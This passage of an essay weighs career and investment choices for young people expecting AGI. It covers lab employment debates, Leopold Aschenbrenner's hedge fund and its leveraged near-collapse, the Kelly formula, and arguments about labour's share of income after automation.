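Even ARC, whose work is mostly theory, is hiring an "automation lead" to hand as much of its research as possible to AI. Christiano thinks AI might stay bad at conceptual research for a while after it has sped up everything else, because developers train it to produce work that looks good in the short term. If he is right, choosing the question and recognising a bad answer will be the last parts of the job that AI takes over. Shulman's exercises are decent practice for both.

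Mathematics is further along, and its young researchers are pessimistic. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. The survey measures expectations, not lost jobs, and worried people may have been more willing to answer it.

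The result complicates Christiano's old warning to mathematicians, in which he compared his project with a conventional academic career. That career now looks riskier, so a student gives up less by leaving it. But much of ARC's work is proving theorems, so a student who moved there would still face whatever is worrying the mathematicians.

### Whether to work for a lab at all

Some people in the field think that a student who cares about safety should turn down a lab's offer. On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Critics of the labs have long argued that even a careful company speeds up the race by competing in it, which may cancel out the good its safety research does.

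Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended working inside a lab in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. Karnofsky argues that a company with leading models can do things outside groups can't, such as finding safety measures so cheap that its rivals adopt them, or showing the world how powerful models behave in real use. He compares this to the campaigns that got food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, which did more for hens than pushing for new laws had. He expects that if everyone who shared his fears left the labs, AI progress would slow only a little, and the people still building it would worry less about the dangers.

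He acknowledged that his wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder, so nobody would have considered him neutral wherever he worked. That reason for joining Anthropic doesn't apply to a 22-year-old. He also said that plenty of outside organisations do excellent work and that not everyone should work at Anthropic.

Karnofsky's case depends on his belief that most of the companies don't want to slow down, which looks less certain than it did in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI leaders were warning that progress was outrunning the ability to keep AI safe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown that month, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. If they mean it, the labs are closer to a situation Karnofsky said they weren't in, where each would slow down if the others did, and an agreement between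 them could achieve much more than one company's good example. But they may not mean it, since supporting a slowdown requires nothing of them until somebody enforces one.

For a new graduate, the type of job matters more than which company it is at. Karnofsky's argument applies to people who work on safety, and much less to performance engineers, whose work makes models cheaper to run and helps a lab compete whether or not anyone makes the models safer. A student who finds Bengio more convincing can still use the fellowships, since the groups that mentor MATS fellows include ARC, the British government's AI Security Institute and LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded.

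People also move between the two sides. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and spent the next five years at a nonprofit and in government. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI.

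## Turn ability into capital

Leopold Aschenbrenner also left OpenAI, but he was fired. Two months later, in June 2024, he was launching Situational Awareness, an investment firm that would bet on AGI. In the episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Patel asked him why anyone who expected AGI within a few years would start an investment firm. Aschenbrenner explained his own choice and didn't present it as advice, but his answer is relevant to other young people because he was 22 and his main asset, like a bright student's, was his intelligence. He expected AI to make that asset much less valuable before he turned 30.

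### A hedge against being automated

Aschenbrenner started at Columbia at 15 and graduated at 19 as valedictorian. He told Patel that being smart had made him special, but "in four years, it might not matter because it's automatable". By contrast, he thought "capital will really matter" in the decade after AGI, which he expected to be the wildest of all. He guessed that if markets suddenly understood that AGI was coming, an investor who had prepared might make 100 times their money, or more with the right bets in the right order.

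A friend of Aschenbrenner's joked that his firm was a perfect hedge, an investment that pays off when something else you own loses value. If AGI comes this decade, his skills will lose value, but he has already turned them into financial capital. If it doesn't, the firm will do badly, but he will still be in his twenties and still smart. He faced the earlier choice between studying and saving, except that he could use his ability to raise capital directly.

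The same hedge suits some careers better than others. A translator who owns shares in AI companies has some protection, because the shares should rise if AI takes over translation. A researcher at a frontier lab who owns the same shares could lose both savings and job in an AI slump. Aschenbrenner is closer to the researcher. The fund's spokesperson told Fortune in October 2025 that he has almost all his wealth in it, so his only protection in a slump is that he is young enough to have time to recover.

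### The freedom to speak

His second reason was independence. He said that most people who saw AGI coming worked at labs or in other positions where they couldn't talk about it. He wanted the firm to be a "brain trust" that could speak publicly and advise important people.

Aschenbrenner had just lost his job at OpenAI, by his account because he had spoken up. In 2023 he wrote a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board and received a formal warning. OpenAI later fired him for leaking. He says the leak was a document about safety measures on the way to AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, which was normal practice at the company. He also says OpenAI told him that without the memo, he would have been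 warned rather than fired. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

When he left, he turned down equity worth close to $1 million because he would have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Few 22-year-olds could afford to do that. But working for a company that pays partly in shares, as his did, is a more ordinary way to turn ability into capital.

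Running a fund creates its own conflicts of interest. Douglas, a friend and former roommate, told Fortune that Aschenbrenner was gaining credibility by putting money behind his beliefs. Some former colleagues thought he was using fears about AI to raise money. He can now criticise OpenAI more freely, but Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (November 2026) estimates that his fund has a $5 billion stake in Anthropic, out of a little over $10 billion in total. His wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. Outsiders should discount what he says about Anthropic, much as they would an employee's opinion.

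### Mistimed bets, landlords and property rights

Patel pointed out that many investors were right about the internet and still lost money, because they bought and sold at the wrong times. Aschenbrenner agreed that "not blowing up is task number one and two". He said the firm had to survive being wrong a few times, for example if AI progress stalled for a year. It also had to make its bets in the right order. Nvidia came first because AI already brought in much of its revenue. At the chip manufacturer TSMC, AI brought in only a couple of percent of revenue, so even several doublings would barely have moved the total.

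Later in the sequence, AGI could push share prices down. Aschenbrenner expects companies to borrow enormous sums to build computing clusters and robot factories, while people who expect to be richer soon see less reason to save. Both would raise interest rates, and higher rates make future profits worth less today. At a rate of 2% after inflation, a profit of $100 ten years from now is worth $82 today. At 10%, which he saw as a serious possibility before 2030, it is worth $39. A student who buys AI shares and holds them could therefore do poorly even if they are right about AGI.

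Patel also worried that Aschenbrenner would end up like someone who owned a lot of farmland before the Industrial Revolution. As far as Patel knew, the landed gentry hadn't captured the gains from industry. He added that even the man with the steam engine didn't make that much, because most of the benefits spread through society. Aschenbrenner replied that the landowner should sell the land and invest in the people building the new industries. That answers the point about land but not the one about the steam engine.

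Patel's last doubt was whether anyone would respect his brokerage account in an economy growing 50% a year, which would double about every 20 months. Aschenbrenner said that was "pretty deep into it" and that he thought property rights would hold. His plan depends on this, but he gave no argument for it. Even if property rights hold, a government could tax away much of the gain.

### Right about AI, and down 67% in a month

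The fund buys shares in companies that supply the AI boom, such as chipmakers and power companies, and until this summer it also bet against companies that AI might hurt. It started well. Fortune reported in October 2025 that it had more than $1.5 billion in assets and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. Carl Shulman, whose working habits Patel had asked about in 2023, was its director of research. In the first half of 2026, the fund returned 439%.

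The fund then nearly collapsed. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that it had grown to $45 billion and was borrowing $3 to $4 for every dollar of its own. (Hedgeweek gives its earlier size as more than $20 billion.) An investor who has $1 and borrows $3 owns $4 of shares, so a 25% fall wipes out the original dollar. In late July, memory-chip stocks fell about 30%. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. Its banks demanded more collateral, so it sold shares to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of the fund's shares in public companies for more than 10% below market value. The fund was left with about $10 billion.

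Few of the forecasts behind the fund had failed. Stephen Witt's New Yorker profile, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), credits Aschenbrenner with predicting that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget by 2027 and that traditional software firms would struggle as AI automated their work. The hedge failed even though AI was advancing fast, which was the situation it was meant for. Without borrowing, a 30% fall would have cost him 30%, and he could have waited for prices to recover. Borrowing meant he had to be right about prices every week rather than about AI over a decade.

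Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that fortunes come from how a trade is structured, not from being right. The investor Cliff Asness joked to The Free Press that "you never go full Kelly". The Kelly formula gives the share of your wealth to stake on each bet for the fastest long-run growth. Suppose each bet either doubles your stake or loses it, and you win 60% of the time. Under the formula, you would stake 20% of your wealth each time. After 60 wins and 40 losses, you would have about 7.5 times what you started with. If you had staked half your wealth each time, the same results would have lost you 97% of what you started with.

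The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to the investor letter described in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). The fund has stopped borrowing and is hiring a chief risk officer. In the letter, Aschenbrenner promises "volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never", but he may borrow again at lower levels. In August, the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked banks for information about the fund's trading. Such an inquiry doesn't mean the fund is its target and may lead to nothing (Fortune, 2026).

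### What $5,000 can do

Suppose a 20-year-old invests $5,000 and it grows 100-fold, Aschenbrenner's optimistic figure, to $500,000. A graduate who earns $60,000 a year would make $2.4 million over 40 years, so even this return would replace only about a fifth of the pay the student could lose to AI.

The fund's actual results are less dramatic. If the returns that Fortune, Varun and Dina give are comparable, $5,000 invested at the start of 2025 would have grown to about $82,000 by the end of June 2026, then fallen to $29,000 three months later. The same amount invested at the end of June would have fallen to $1,750 over those three months. The Decoder reports that Aschenbrenner was inviting investors to put in new money within days of the collapse.

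Aschenbrenner started by managing other people's money rather than $5,000 of his own savings. The money came from Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Hedge fund managers commonly keep a fifth of the profits, so one who doubles $1 billion can earn $200 million without investing anything of his own. Aschenbrenner turned his reputation into capital, which a student without one can't do by opening a brokerage account.

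Others on the show made smaller changes. Bricken stopped contributing to his retirement savings, and Patel bought Nvidia shares. These are nearly opposite responses to short timelines. If capital becomes more valuable after AGI, a young person should save more, though perhaps not in an account that penalises withdrawals before old age. Stopping contributions makes more sense for someone who expects money to matter less by then, or who already has a stake in AI through an employer. Patel's purchase follows Aschenbrenner's 2024 reasoning, but Aschenbrenner predicted in his November 2026 letter that Nvidia will lose value.

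### Who gets paid after AGI

Patel later gave a better answer to his own point about the steam engine. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), he and Trammell, an economist at Stanford, argue that workers shared in past growth because labour and capital were complements. A hammer is worth little without someone to swing it, so as hammers pile up, workers become scarce and wages rise. They think this is why the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong that inequality had always tended to grow without redistribution. But if machines can do everything workers do, more capital no longer makes workers scarce. They expect labour's share of income, historically about two-thirds, to fall to zero, and inequality to keep rising.

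How much this hurts workers depends on how easily machines can replace them, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Capital and labour count as complements here when σ is below 1 and as substitutes when it is above 1. In a standard model, if capital initially earns half as much income as labour and capital per worker then grows *k*-fold, the ratio of capital's income to labour's becomes ½ × *k*^((σ−1)/σ). For a 100-fold increase in capital with the same number of workers, *k* is 100.

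| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.5 times as large | 16 times as large |
| Wages | 2.2 times as high | 4 times as high |
| Labour's share of income | 99.5% | 17% |

Workers get a much smaller share of income when σ is 2, but their wages rise more because total income is so much larger. Full automation is worse for workers than either case. If a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, nobody will pay the worker more than the machine costs, and wages could fall as machines get cheaper.

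Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He thinks the argument mixes up several questions, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out, which matters because owners must spend part of their income on replacements. According to TBPN Digest's *AI, inequality, and the 22nd century* (2026), Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, has asked whether inequality would matter if robots made everything people wanted. It would matter less if everyone had a claim on what the robots made, but someone with no wages, savings or public support would have none.

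Trammell and Patel's conclusion also helps small investors less than it first appears to. Patel expects the winners to be the descendants of "the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors". *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of the essay, explains that many of the best AI investments are private and closed to ordinary people. By the time they open up, much of the growth may be over. Anthropic hopes to go public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. For its shares to rise 100-fold from there, it would have to be worth $140 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year.

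A few thousand dollars won't make a student one of the owners, then, but it could pay for several months of looking for work or trying something risky, as Patel's grant did for him. That is a good reason to keep some of it in cash.

### History classes, but no graduate school

A student with little money has to build the ability first. Aschenbrenner majored in mathematics, statistics and economics, and told Patel that he shouldn't have done all three. His best courses were history classes with amazing professors, and he recommends that students take courses like those. He named the historian Adam Tooze and Richard Betts's class on war, peace and strategy. History was also useful for his work, since much of *Situational Awareness* is about rivalry between states.

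Aschenbrenner considered becoming an academic economist. At 17 he had written a paper on economic growth and existential risk that greatly impressed the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen told him he was one of the best young economists he had ever met, but that he should probably not go to graduate school. Aschenbrenner also thought academic economics had become "decadent", with 200-page papers on narrow questions and models too complicated for anyone to see how they produced their results. He still uses economic reasoning when he extends trends in AI.

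Cowen's advice was for one unusual student, who already had a publishable paper and soon had a job at a foundation. Someone who needs a doctorate for research experience or a visa has more to lose by skipping it. Aschenbrenner graduated in 2021, so a five- or six-year doctorate would have ended in 2026 or 2027. A student who starts one now would finish in 2031 or 2032, after the date by which Patel expects superintelligence.
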